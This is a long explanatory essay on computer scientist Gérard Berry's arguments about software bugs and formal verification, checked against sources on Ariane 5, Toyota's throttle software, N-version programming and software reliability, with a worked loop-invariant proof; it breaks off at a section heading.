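# Gérard Berry on software bugs, formal verification and the reliability of critical software

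## Who Gérard Berry is and what he argues about bugs

Gérard Berry is a French computer scientist who designed the programming language Esterel and taught for many years at the Collège de France in Paris, where lectures are open to everyone. Since at least 1996 he has made much the same argument to managers, engineers and the general public. He says that software errors are common and that a tiny one can kill people or destroy a rocket. They come from the people who design and write programs, because the machine only carries out its instructions. Testing finds many of these errors but cannot show that none remain. Where lives depend on a program, Berry therefore wants it written in a language that makes mistakes harder to make, and then mathematically proved to behave as it should.

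Berry met his first computer in 1968 as a student at the École polytechnique, he told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. According to *Gérard Berry*, the Collège de France's official biography, he did research at the École des mines de Paris and at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, from 1970 to 2000. His early work was theoretical and dealt largely with semantics, the mathematical definition of what a program means. His work on the programming language Esterel began with a practical problem. Berry told Schafer (2014), in *Entre recherche et industrie, langages et inter-section des sciences*, that his laboratory entered a race for small self-driving cars in the early 1980s, when programming languages dealt poorly with time and events. He and his colleagues decided to program as if the computer reacted to every event instantly. In practice, the computer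 only has to keep up with the process it controls. Esterel became one of the first synchronous languages, in which a program reacts to its inputs in successive logical instants and always gives the same outputs for the same history of inputs. Dassault Aviation adopted it while developing the Rafale fighter.

Berry also had a commercial stake in the argument. Esterel Technologies, founded in 2000, sold design and verification tools for critical systems, and Berry was its chief scientist from 2001 to 2009. The company bought SCADE, a tool based on the related language Lustre. Berry dated the purchase to 2003 in his account to Schafer, but to 2002 in *La programmation* (Meyer, Berry and colleagues, 2025), the record of a session at the Académie des technologies. The company's hardware branch closed in 2009. Ansys, an American engineering-software company, bought the software side in 2012, and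 Synopsys bought Ansys in 2025, for $35 billion by Berry's account.

Berry's ties to industry are older than the company. He sold a licence for Esterel's source code to Synopsys around 1994 or 1995. In *Discours de Gérard Berry, Médaille d'or du CNRS*, Berry (2014) says that in the late 1990s his laboratory received yearly cheques of $70,000 from Intel, $50,000 from Cadence and $30,000 from Synopsys, and that he advised all three. He has been open about these ties. *Pourquoi et comment le monde devient numérique*, the written summary of his 2007–08 course, states that his own company develops and sells Lustre and Esterel, and mentions that he demonstrated a proof in class with Esterel Studio, one of its products. These ties don't make his argument wrong, and some of his best examples are other people's work, but they are a good reason to check his examples against other sources.

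Berry held two one-year chairs at the Collège de France, in 2007–08 and 2009–10, and then a permanent one from 2012 to 2019. In 2014 he received the gold medal of the CNRS, France's national research centre. Abiteboul, Fribourg and Goubault-Larrecq (2014), in *Gérard Berry*, noted that he was only the second computer scientist to win it, and called him a "tracker of bugs". In their summary, his approach emphasises the early stages of the work, because more testing would find more errors but better languages and design tools would prevent many of them.

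### A fast, exact and stupid machine

Berry's argument starts from a comparison between people and computers. He told Communications of the ACM that a computer is "really fast, really exact, and completely stupid". He once taught this to a class of children by playing a robot that they had to steer across the room. One child told him to lift his left leg, and when another then told him to lift his right, he fell on the floor. Each instruction was reasonable alone, but a person would have put the left leg down before lifting the right. Berry calls a computer an "error amplifier" because it has no common sense.

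Berry used a different analogy for managers. In *Logiciels : comment chasser les bugs ?* (1996), a talk at the École de Paris du management, he asked his listeners to describe in every detail how a company runs, for staff who were entirely stupid and entirely obedient. They would need millions of instructions, and nobody would expect the result to work. Real companies survive bad orders because employees query them or quietly do something sensible instead. But a computer carries out a bad instruction with what Berry called "absolute professional conscientiousness". He used the phrase again in the slides for *Prouver les programmes* (2015) to argue that a program should stop as soon as a check fails, since otherwise the machine will run all the code that follows, however dangerous that has become.

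Berry claims that engineers who treat software as a lighter kind of mechanics will get it wrong. A mechanical part usually works for a while and then wears out, but software does not wear, so an error that shows up after years of service was there from the first day. Mechanical parts also have tolerances, and a shaft that is slightly off will often still turn, whereas two extra characters in a program can change everything. Bertrand Meyer, who organised the session recorded by Meyer and colleagues, gave a similar example, in which changing one of the roughly ten billion bits in Windows 11 either goes unnoticed for years or stops the whole system. Berry describes a large program as a big invisible object, so nobody can find out whether it is correct by looking at it, and it has far too many possible behaviours to try one by one.

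Berry concludes that the usual reliability figures make little sense for software. In 1996 he mocked the claim that a program is "96% reliable". Berry (2019) recalls in *Où va l'informatique ?* that, while he was assessing the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear power stations, a scientific committee asked him for the probability that a bug remained in the program. He answered that it was zero if there was no bug and one if there was. When the members objected, he asked them for the probability that Pythagoras's theorem is true. He told them that a program is a theorem and that a theorem never breaks down.

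The committee had more of a point than the story suggests. A program either contains a bug or doesn't, but nobody in the room knew which, and a probability is a normal way to express that uncertainty. How often a remaining bug causes trouble also depends on how often the inputs that trigger it occur, which engineers can estimate. Berry's answer is a stronger objection to applying to software the failure rates that engineers get by watching many copies of a part wear out. The same reasoning counts against simply duplicating a program, because the second copy contains the same bug and will fail on the same input, whereas a spare part may well hold when the first wears out.

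His claim that the error is always human comes close to being true by definition. In *Le logiciel, sa construction et ses bugs*, Berry (2023) allowed that the fault may lie in the programmers' tools, or more rarely in the design of the chip, but he counted these as human errors too, since people made the tools and the chip. He does not call physical defects bugs, though they do occur. He explained in his 2007–08 course that a speck of dust can ruin a chip, which is why manufacturers test every one they make.

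### Terms

A bug is an error in a program or its design that makes a system behave wrongly. It need not involve a computer. In 1996, Berry gave the example of a written procedure for train drivers with brake trouble. The procedure described case A, then case B. Drivers had to purge the brake circuit in both cases, but that instruction appeared only at the end of case B. A driver in case A had no reason to read that far, and Berry held the flaw partly responsible for an accident at the Gare de Lyon in Paris.

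Engineers can call a program's behaviour wrong only if they have a specification, a statement of what the program must do and under what conditions. This is easy to write for a program that sorts a list. The output must be in order and contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Nobody can specify an aircraft's flight controls so neatly. For such systems, engineers settle for a collection of separate properties. A lift, for instance, must never move with its door open and must eventually serve every floor. Bad specifications also cause bugs. Berry has quoted one for a nuclear safety system that required the software to "react accordingly" if many alarms arrived close together, which left the programmer to work out what the right reaction was.

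Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what the specification requires. The number of possible cases is generally unlimited, so testing never covers them all. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer's help and without running the program, that it has a stated property in every case the model covers. In the summary of his 2007–08 course, Berry says the method gives 100% guarantees but runs into difficulty when the questions are too hard or the programs too big.

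How much of this effort a program deserves depends on the harm its failure would do. Software is critical if its failure can kill people or destroy an expensive system. Berry's 2015 slide listed certification for flight controls and brakes. Certification means that an authority approves a system after checking evidence that its makers built and verified it to a required standard. Berry asked for speed and quality in telephones and games. Next to pacemakers and surgical robots, he wrote "real certification (I dare hope!)".

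French distinguishes *sûreté* (here "safety"), which is correct behaviour in all cases, from *sécurité* ("security"), which is resistance to attack. One small bug can damage both. Berry's 2023 example is a financial firm whose management program started normally every morning except Wednesday. At start-up, the system wrote the name of the day into memory, where the programmers had reserved eight characters for it. The next position was where an operator could type "y" to start in maintenance mode. "Wednesday" has nine letters, so its final "y" landed there and triggered maintenance mode. An attacker who finds a similar overflow may be able to choose what is written beyond the reserved space.

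### Three enemies in 1996

Berry gave the École de Paris talk four months after a software error caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, and he used it to name three enemies of anyone who makes software. He put the bug first because its cost is out of all proportion to its size. He said that nobody can claim to have removed every bug from a program.

The second enemy was divergence, when a project keeps spending money and never finishes. Taurus, a plan to computerise the London stock exchange, cost 3.5 billion francs before its sponsors abandoned it. A project that never delivers can still cause bugs indirectly, because its owners often have to put in a last-minute substitute, which may be no sounder.

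Berry called the third enemy fossilisation. Once a program works, nobody dares to change it, while everything around it ages. American air traffic control still depended on old, custom-made IBM machines. Spare parts were scarce, the software would not run on anything else, and the replacement project was itself diverging. Berry also counted the year 2000 problem as fossilisation. Old business programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and in some cases nobody knew how they worked any more. Asked about it in 2023, he said it had never been a bug. Programmers had chosen a short date format, and their programs then proved very hard to repair.

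The two later enemies explain why bugs survive in organisations full of competent people, which carelessness alone does not explain. Berry pointed out that Ariane's project management had been beyond reproach. However, it worked through forms, without examining content.

### What changed after 1996

Berry returns to the obedient machine, the designer's responsibility and the contrast with mechanics in all his later talks. His expectations of proof changed more. In 1996, a listener understood him to mean that verifying software was hopeless for mathematical reasons. Berry answered that it was hopeless for people, but not for mathematics. His team already used a program that evaluated enormous logical formulas to confirm, after each change to a piece of Esterel software, that certain critical behaviours had stayed the same. But he limited the claim to "fairly precise domains", with communication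 protocols as the best case, and thought large business systems were an entirely different matter.

Berry closed his inaugural lecture, *Pourquoi et comment le monde devient numérique*, in January 2008 with open questions, including whether we would learn to control bugs or have to live with them. By March 2015 he was giving a lecture series on proof, built on the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Underneath the remark, Berry wrote, "Can we do better? Yes!" In April 2019 he went further, saying that the software of two automatic Paris metro lines had never needed testing because its makers had verified it mathematically. He also said that Xavier Leroy had created a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, with a proof that it contained no error.

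Those are his boldest statements, and they go beyond his own definitions, since a proof covers only the properties that someone has stated. The announcement of the 2023 talk is worded more carefully and refers to proving the absence of "(certain) bugs". At the June 2025 session he said the theory behind the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) had revolutionised the field, and he described automatic verification tools used in the car and aircraft industries. He also called testing fundamental and complained that programmers neglect it.

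Berry at first treated security as a side issue but later gave it as much weight as safety. The three enemies of 1996 do not include attackers, and the 2008 slides give them one line, on tiny browser bugs that open the way to large attacks. The publisher Odile Jacob lists both bugs and security holes among the subjects of the English edition of his 2017 book, *L'Hyperpuissance de l'informatique*. In *Algorithmes, machines et langages*, Berry (2022) writes that in 2018–19, his last year at the Collège de France, he stressed two subjects as essential for the future, safety and security, and he gave security its own lecture. In April 2019 he told the École de Paris that researchers had shown how to take full control of a Jeep Cherokee through its car radio. By 2023 he judged the state of safety "not very good" and that of security "bad". He estimated that each new release of macOS, Windows or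 even Linux contained between 5 and 30 bugs like the Wednesday bug, and probably many more that nobody had reported.

This shift makes proof more urgent and also harder to achieve. In 1996 the dangerous programs were mostly in rockets, aircraft and medical machines, and there were few enough that one could imagine proving the important parts. Now that attackers exploit bugs, an overflow in an ordinary browser or a hospital's office computer is dangerous too, and there is far too much such code to prove. Asked in 2023 whether the law should require formal proof for all software, Berry said no, because too few people are able to do it. He asked instead for programs that catch array overflows and for languages such as Rust, which prevent errors that are easy to make in the older language C. He warned that adding such checks to an existing program is ten times harder than including them from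 the start.

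## How small software errors become accidents

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from Kourou, in French Guiana, on 4 June 1996 and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Four months later, in *Logiciels*, Berry (1996) explained the failure to an audience of managers as a chain of four circumstances. He could give this detail because an independent board set up by the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES had already published its findings. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) supports his account in outline but shows that he got several details wrong.

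### Ariane 5, step by step

A rocket has to keep measuring which way it is pointing. Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units for this, each with laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and a small computer. One unit supplied the data while the other ran alongside it as a backup, with identical hardware and software. The main computer read the data and swivelled the engine nozzles to keep the rocket on course.

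The trouble began in code that Ariane 5 did not need. Before launch, each unit must align itself by working out which way is down and which way is north. On earlier Ariane rockets this took 45 minutes or more, so a brief hold late in the countdown could make the rocket miss its launch window. Engineers therefore let the alignment function run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the countdown could restart quickly. Berry said the feature had been useful in only one real launch, which the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board identifies as Flight 33 in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its designers kept the function, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results were meaningless.

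One of those results was the "horizontal bias", which indicates how precise the alignment is. It depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and Berry simply called it the horizontal velocity. The program calculated it as a floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Berry said the floating-point number had 32 bits, but the Board says 64. This mistake does not affect his argument, since either format can hold numbers far too big for 16 bits. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the value went over the limit just under 37 seconds into the sequence.

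Berry knew that someone had thought about overflows, because the code protected some variables against them but not others. He wondered whether the aim had been to save computing time, though deleting the useless code would have saved more. The Board heard much the same explanation, that the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer. Engineers had analysed every operation that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. Berry told a listener that CNES had ordered a check for overflows that covered everything except the fatal line. According to the Board, the engineers did consider the horizontal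 bias but wrongly concluded that it didn't need protection.

The failed conversion raised an exception, a signal that the computer could not complete an operation. For any exception, the specification required the unit to report the failure, store the details and shut down its processor. Berry traced this to a rule that space engineers had carried over from mechanics, where a failure is not serious if the system detects it, because a spare can take over. The Board, too, blamed a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures". But the spare was running the same program on the same flight. ESA's press summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), described the two failures as simultaneous, but the full report shows that the spare failed about 0.05 seconds before the active unit, so the main computer had nothing to switch to.

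Berry went straight from there to the loss of the rocket, which leaves out a second error. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, started to break up and destroyed itself, as its designers intended in such a case. Both inertial units were still in working order.

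The Board thought that the decision to stop the processor had "finally proved fatal", and recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best estimate. This is in tension with Berry's later advice that a program should stop as soon as a check fails. Stopping makes sense for a train or a hospital machine, which can wait safely for someone to look at it, but not for a rocket 30 seconds after lift-off.

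Two of his other remarks need adjusting. He said the Board had asked for software production to be simplified "by an order of magnitude" because it involved too many subcontractors. The Board made a milder recommendation, for more transparent cooperation between the partners with clear lines of authority. He also guessed that nobody had tested the units on the real trajectory because of cost, but the Board gives other reasons. The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, and in 1992 the project replaced the real units with simulated ones in its full-flight tests, partly because the test signals could not match the units' precision. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision risky. It also concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault, so Ariane 5 is a poor example of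 the limits of testing, though a very good one of a tiny error causing an enormous loss.

### Would a different program have helped?

Berry pointed out that the bug was deterministic, so a hundred rockets would all have exploded in the same place. An identical spare gave no protection because the same bug would make it fail too.

The usual reply is to run a different program on the spare. Engineers call this N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, and the system compares their outputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Berry objected in 1996 that two programs cost twice as much to develop, and he doubted that this was the best way to spend the money. His second objection was that someone has to decide what happens when the programs disagree, and he had seen systems that just took the answer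 of the one on the left.

A system running three programs can accept the majority result, while one running only two has no majority when they disagree but can treat the disagreement as an alarm if it has something safe to do next. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two such systems from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between the two programs that controlled the slats and flaps disconnected the system, and the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. As for cost, The Shape of Code reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have begun to experiment with many implementations of one specification.

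More seriously, the method relies on the versions failing at different times. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986.

Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar echoes, check them against fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities in the specification. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. This produced 27 versions, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. They then ran all the versions on one million random inputs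 and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. To test whether the programs failed independently, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more would fail on the same input if they did. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of the terms P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), so the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates they measured, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million. In fact, two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Their test statistic was 100.51, where any value above 2.33 would have ruled out independence with 99% confidence.

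Programs from both universities contained the shared mistakes, so the students had not copied them from one another. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. Experience did not seem to help much. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs.

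The result has limits, and Knight and Leveson stated most of them. They tested one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs that failed together did not always give the same wrong answer, and a vote might have caught some of these cases. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless, and that engineers should hold off using it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence.

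Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Later evidence is mixed. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a similar study with twenty programs, in which under 12% of the 61 faults were correlated. Most of the correlated faults were trivial, and proper testing would have found them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small differences in how teams develop their programs would do little to prevent shared failures. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the matter debatable.

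Different programs probably help, then, but much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, and least of all when the specification is wrong. Two independent teams writing software for Ariane 5's inertial units would both have received a specification that left out the Ariane 5 trajectory, and orders to shut the processor down after any exception. Language models make extra versions cheaper to produce, but they do not remove this problem. If the same model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did, though this is an untested guess.

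### Toyota and the 89 deaths

Berry's deadliest example is much less well established than the Ariane 5 failure. In 2023 he said that a failure in Toyota's engine-control software "in 2015" had killed 89 people and cost the company more than $2.5 billion in fines and several billion more in class actions. He said the cars raced off at full throttle and nothing could stop them, even with the handbrake on.

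The figure of 89 deaths comes from complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. In May 2010 it said it had received more than 6,200 complaints of sudden acceleration in Toyotas since 2000, and that these mentioned 89 deaths. CBS News' *Toyota "Unintended Acceleration" Has Killed 89* stated the number as fact in its headline, although its first sentence said only that the problem "may have been involved". According to The Express Tribune's *89 deaths linked to Toyota complaints*, NHTSA had not verified the complaints.

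The count also rose with the publicity, from 34 in February 2010 to 93, in 75 complaints, by the end of the year. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) found that 64 of the 75 had arrived since October 2009, when Toyota announced a large recall over floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal. Some came years after the crash, from relatives looking for an explanation. Police suspected alcohol or drugs in twelve of the incidents, and a medical problem may have caused another eleven. Only 21 complaints specifically alleged unintended acceleration. NHTSA believed it could trace just one of the 75 to a vehicle fault. It had no substantial evidence either way for most of the others, so its study does not rule out software faults in some of them.

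NASA, which examined the electronics at NHTSA's request, reported no software flaw that would cause unintended acceleration. It found that two electrical faults could in theory combine to open the throttle, but only in a precise order and within narrow limits, and it saw no sign that this had happened on the road. NHTSA inspected 58 recent crashes and counted 40 as real cases of unintended acceleration. A floor mat had trapped the pedal in one. NHTSA concluded that drivers had most likely pressed the wrong pedal in the other 39, and the car's data recorder showed no braking in 29 of those. The brakes on NHTSA's test cars could overcome a fully open throttle, contrary to what Berry said, although repeated pumping could weaken them.

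Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a critic of the study, disputed this, arguing that NASA's own results showed ways the throttle could open against the driver's wishes without the car recording a fault code.

The best evidence for Berry's view came out two years later in Bookout v. Toyota, a court case about a 2005 Camry crash that killed one of the occupants. Yoshida (2013), in *Toyota Case*, called it the first of several hundred such cases in which a jury heard extensive testimony from experts on embedded software, the kind that runs inside machines. One expert, Michael Barr, testified for the plaintiffs after his team inspected Toyota's code. *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, lists his main points. The car's control board had no hardware to detect and correct memory errors. The program could use more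 working memory than its designers had set aside, and so overwrite other data. A single task, "Task X", set the throttle angle and did several other jobs. If corrupted memory stopped this task, the driver could lose control of the throttle. Barr called the safety architecture "a house of cards", and Berry (2022), in *Le développement du logiciel*, quotes his point that many of the fail-safes could fail at the same time.

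Philip Koopman was the plaintiffs' other software expert. His slides (Koopman, 2014) also record 150 feet of skid marks, which implied that the throttle had been open while the driver was braking. Dunn (2013) reports in *Toyota's killer firmware* that the court ruled against Toyota on 24 October 2013. Barr writes, in an account reposted by Benjaminson (2014), that the jury awarded each victim $1.5 million in compensation and found "reckless disregard". Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

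NASA and Barr cannot both be right about the code, and Barr's list of defects is detailed enough to take seriously. But he showed only how the software could have caused a crash, so the jury had to judge whether it probably had caused this one. Its verdict does not show whether the software caused the other deaths in NHTSA's files.

In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge of wire fraud that had nothing to do with software. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says the company admitted misleading its customers and the regulator, NHTSA, about two mechanical problems: the floor mats and a plastic part that could make the accelerator pedal stick. Toyota had even cancelled a redesign of the pedal orally to hide the problem from NHTSA. Together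 with NHTSA's own penalties of just over $66 million, the total is about half of Berry's figure.

Berry's account is therefore partly right. Expert witnesses did find serious defects in the engine software of a very large carmaker, and a jury did blame that software for a fatal crash. But the date of 2015 is wrong, and the claim that the software killed 89 people is unsupported. Berry seems to have confused two questions that call for opposite burdens of proof. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until they can show that it is correct. By that standard, Barr's findings are enough to reject Toyota's code, whether or not it ever hurt anyone. But counting someone as killed by a bug requires evidence that the bug caused the crash, and for nearly all of the 89, nobody has produced that evidence.

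### Therac-25, the 737 MAX and the Wednesday bug

Berry's medical example is the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer. In 1996 he said, without giving a number or dates, that a series of ordinary mistakes in the interface between the operator and the machine had killed "quite a few people". He stressed that the problem lasted long after people knew about it, because one correction after another was also wrong. Barr similarly said that parts of Toyota's code were so complex that anyone who fixed one bug was likely to create another.

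Berry attributed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, to a fault in the design of the whole system rather than to a bug. He was defending the aviation industry, which he considers particularly serious about software. The distinction is reasonable, since a program can meet its specification and still bring down an aircraft. But he doesn't apply it evenly. Ariane 5's inertial units also shut down as their specification required, and the Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software", yet Berry has always called that failure a bug.

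The financial program that failed only on Wednesdays did no significant harm, but Berry uses it to explain a much bigger danger. In that program, a stray letter overflowed and accidentally triggered maintenance mode. An attacker can cause the same kind of overflow on purpose, and if the extra data reaches memory that determines what the computer does next, the attacker can make the computer run their own program.

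Berry put the Wednesday bug next to a real case from August 2022. Apple had just fixed an error in the kernel, the core of its macOS operating system, that let an application write outside the memory reserved for it. The application could then run any code with the kernel's privileges, which Berry described as taking total control of the machine. The same update fixed a similar error in WebKit, Apple's web-browser engine, that let a malicious web page run an attacker's code. Apple said that attackers might already have used both errors. It fixed each one by improving the check on the limits of the memory area. Berry blamed overconfidence and the pursuit of speed. In 2023 he said that hackers could buy such flaws on the dark web from €50.

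Berry (2015), in *Comment faire des choses intelligentes avec des machines stupides*, warned that many security problems come from very small bugs, including some that don't affect what the program is supposed to do. Attackers also make rare bugs more dangerous, because they search for the inputs that trigger them. Ariane 4 flew safely for years with the faulty conversion on board because its trajectory never produced a number large enough to make it fail, but an attacker would have looked for such a number.

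## What testing can show and what proof adds

Berry built his 2015 course on a remark about testing that Dijkstra made in 1972. Dijkstra wrote that testing can be very effective at revealing bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". A single failed run proves a program wrong, but a successful run gives information only about the inputs it used. In his written summary of the course, Berry adds that engineers struggle in practice to measure how much of a program their tests have checked.

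### Nineteen million paths

Berry's slides contain a small program that shows how quickly the number of possible paths grows. The program begins with a test that decides whether to execute or skip one instruction, then enters a loop. On each pass, a test chooses between a single instruction, which ends the pass, and a longer branch with two further tests, each with two outcomes. That makes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 paths through the body of the loop. With two possible beginnings, n passes give 2 × 5ⁿ paths, which is 10 for one pass, 250 for three and 19,531,250 for ten.

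A single run of three passes could execute every instruction, but it would try only one path out of 250. The coverage rules for aircraft software require something between executing every instruction and trying every path. The formula gives a maximum number of paths, some of which may be impossible because the result of one test in the program can rule out a result of another. If a line never runs during testing, somebody has to find out whether the test runs missed it or no input can reach it. Programs that run side by side and wait for each other are even harder to test. Testing each one thoroughly reveals little about how they interact, and Berry warns that the number of interactions can grow exponentially.

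Even a tester who tried every path could miss a bug that depends on the size of a number. Xavier Leroy, the main author of the CompCert compiler and a professor at the Collège de France since 2018, gives the example of binary search, which finds a value in a sorted table by looking in the middle and discarding half the table each time. To find the middle, programmers add the lowest and highest positions and divide by two. In a huge table the sum is too big for the computer's integers, and a Java program then stops with an error. According to Leroy (2021), in *Logiques de programmes*, Derrick Lehmer published the modern algorithm in 1960, but nobody reported the bug in Java's standard library until 2004. Few people test with tables that large, and the failure appears only on a 64-bit machine with several gigabytes of memory. The bug is also hard to spot by reading the code, because the formula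 looks so familiar.

### Can a bug have a probability?

In 2015 Berry repeated his objection to reliability figures for software, listing calculations of the "probability of bugs" among the habits that encourage bugs. Butler and Finelli give the best reply in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They share his premise that a program is simply correct or incorrect, but they calculate how often it will fail on the unpredictable inputs it receives in use.

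If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second reads 360,000 on a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, p must be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Such a program would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers running a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

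Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by calculating what a long run without failures implies about future reliability. If a program has run for t hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, then on their assumptions the chance that it runs another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). It therefore has an even chance of lasting another t hours. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the program must first run for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. Prior confidence in the program reduces the testing needed, but only to a feasible amount for someone who already largely believed that the program was that reliable.

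Fixing bugs along the way doesn't make the method work, because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. The usual requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, though it officially excludes software faults. The target isn't excessively strict, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

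Berry is wrong to dismiss the probabilities, but they support his conclusion about testing better than his own argument does. They also show where testing is enough. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the requirement for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor as one failure per thousand demands. A system that only just met this requirement would have about a 1% chance of completing 4,600 realistic trials without failing, and engineers can run that many. The committee that annoyed Berry was also asking about emergency shutdown software. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, but probably not in every case.

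### Proving a factorial

Berry usually illustrates proof with a program that calculates a factorial, n! = 1 × 2 × … × n. In the version in *A la chasse aux bugs* (Berry, 2008), the variables r and i both start at 1. The program then increases i by 1 at a time up to n, multiplying r by i at each step. For n = 4, r goes from 1 to 2, then 6, then 24. A tester could then try n = 5 and n = 6, but a proof covers every n.

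The proof assumes the precondition n ≥ 1 and does not cover other inputs. It relies on the loop invariant r = i!, which must hold before the loop starts and after every pass. At the start, r and i are both 1, and 1! = 1, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds before a pass. The program adds one to i, so r now equals (i − 1)!. It then multiplies r by i, and since (i − 1)! × i = i!, the invariant holds again. The loop ends when i = n, so the program returns n!. It does reach that point, because i grows by one on each pass.

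Alan Turing had outlined this method in 1949, also using a factorial as his example. He proposed that programmers write definite assertions that someone else could check one at a time. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare turned the idea into a full theory in the late 1960s.

The method also works on Berry's program with 19.5 million paths. The hard part is finding an invariant for the program's loop. One then has to check that both ways into the loop establish the invariant, that each of the five ways through the body preserves it, and that it gives the right result when the loop ends. These eight checks cover any number of passes.

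Nobody can automate all of this, because Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Berry illustrates how hard this question can be with a short loop that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards until it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The loop runs for ever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so finding out whether it stops would settle a famous problem in number theory.

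### Where the proof stops

The proof treats r as a whole number that can be as large as it likes. In C, on most computers, r has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The factorial of 12 is 479,001,600, which fits, but the factorial of 13 is 6,227,020,800, which is too large. The C standard does not define what happens next. Many machines would drop the extra bits and return 1,932,053,504, which looks like a reasonable answer. The proof is mathematically valid, but the program is wrong for every n above 12.

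Engineers can repair this by adding n ≤ 12 to the precondition. They can also put 32-bit arithmetic into the model, and the proof will then fail at the multiplication and expose the bug. But somebody has to think of the overflow first, and on Ariane 5 the engineers wrongly assumed that a number would fit. Berry writes in his course summary that a property proved true is true in all circumstances, which has to mean all the circumstances in the model.

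In 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth warned readers about some code of his: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proofs can contain mistakes, though they expected better tools to reduce that risk greatly. A proof also concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings rather than the product in the real world, and no tool can remove that difficulty. They thought proof might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said no such problem existed yet.

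### Checking every state of a lift

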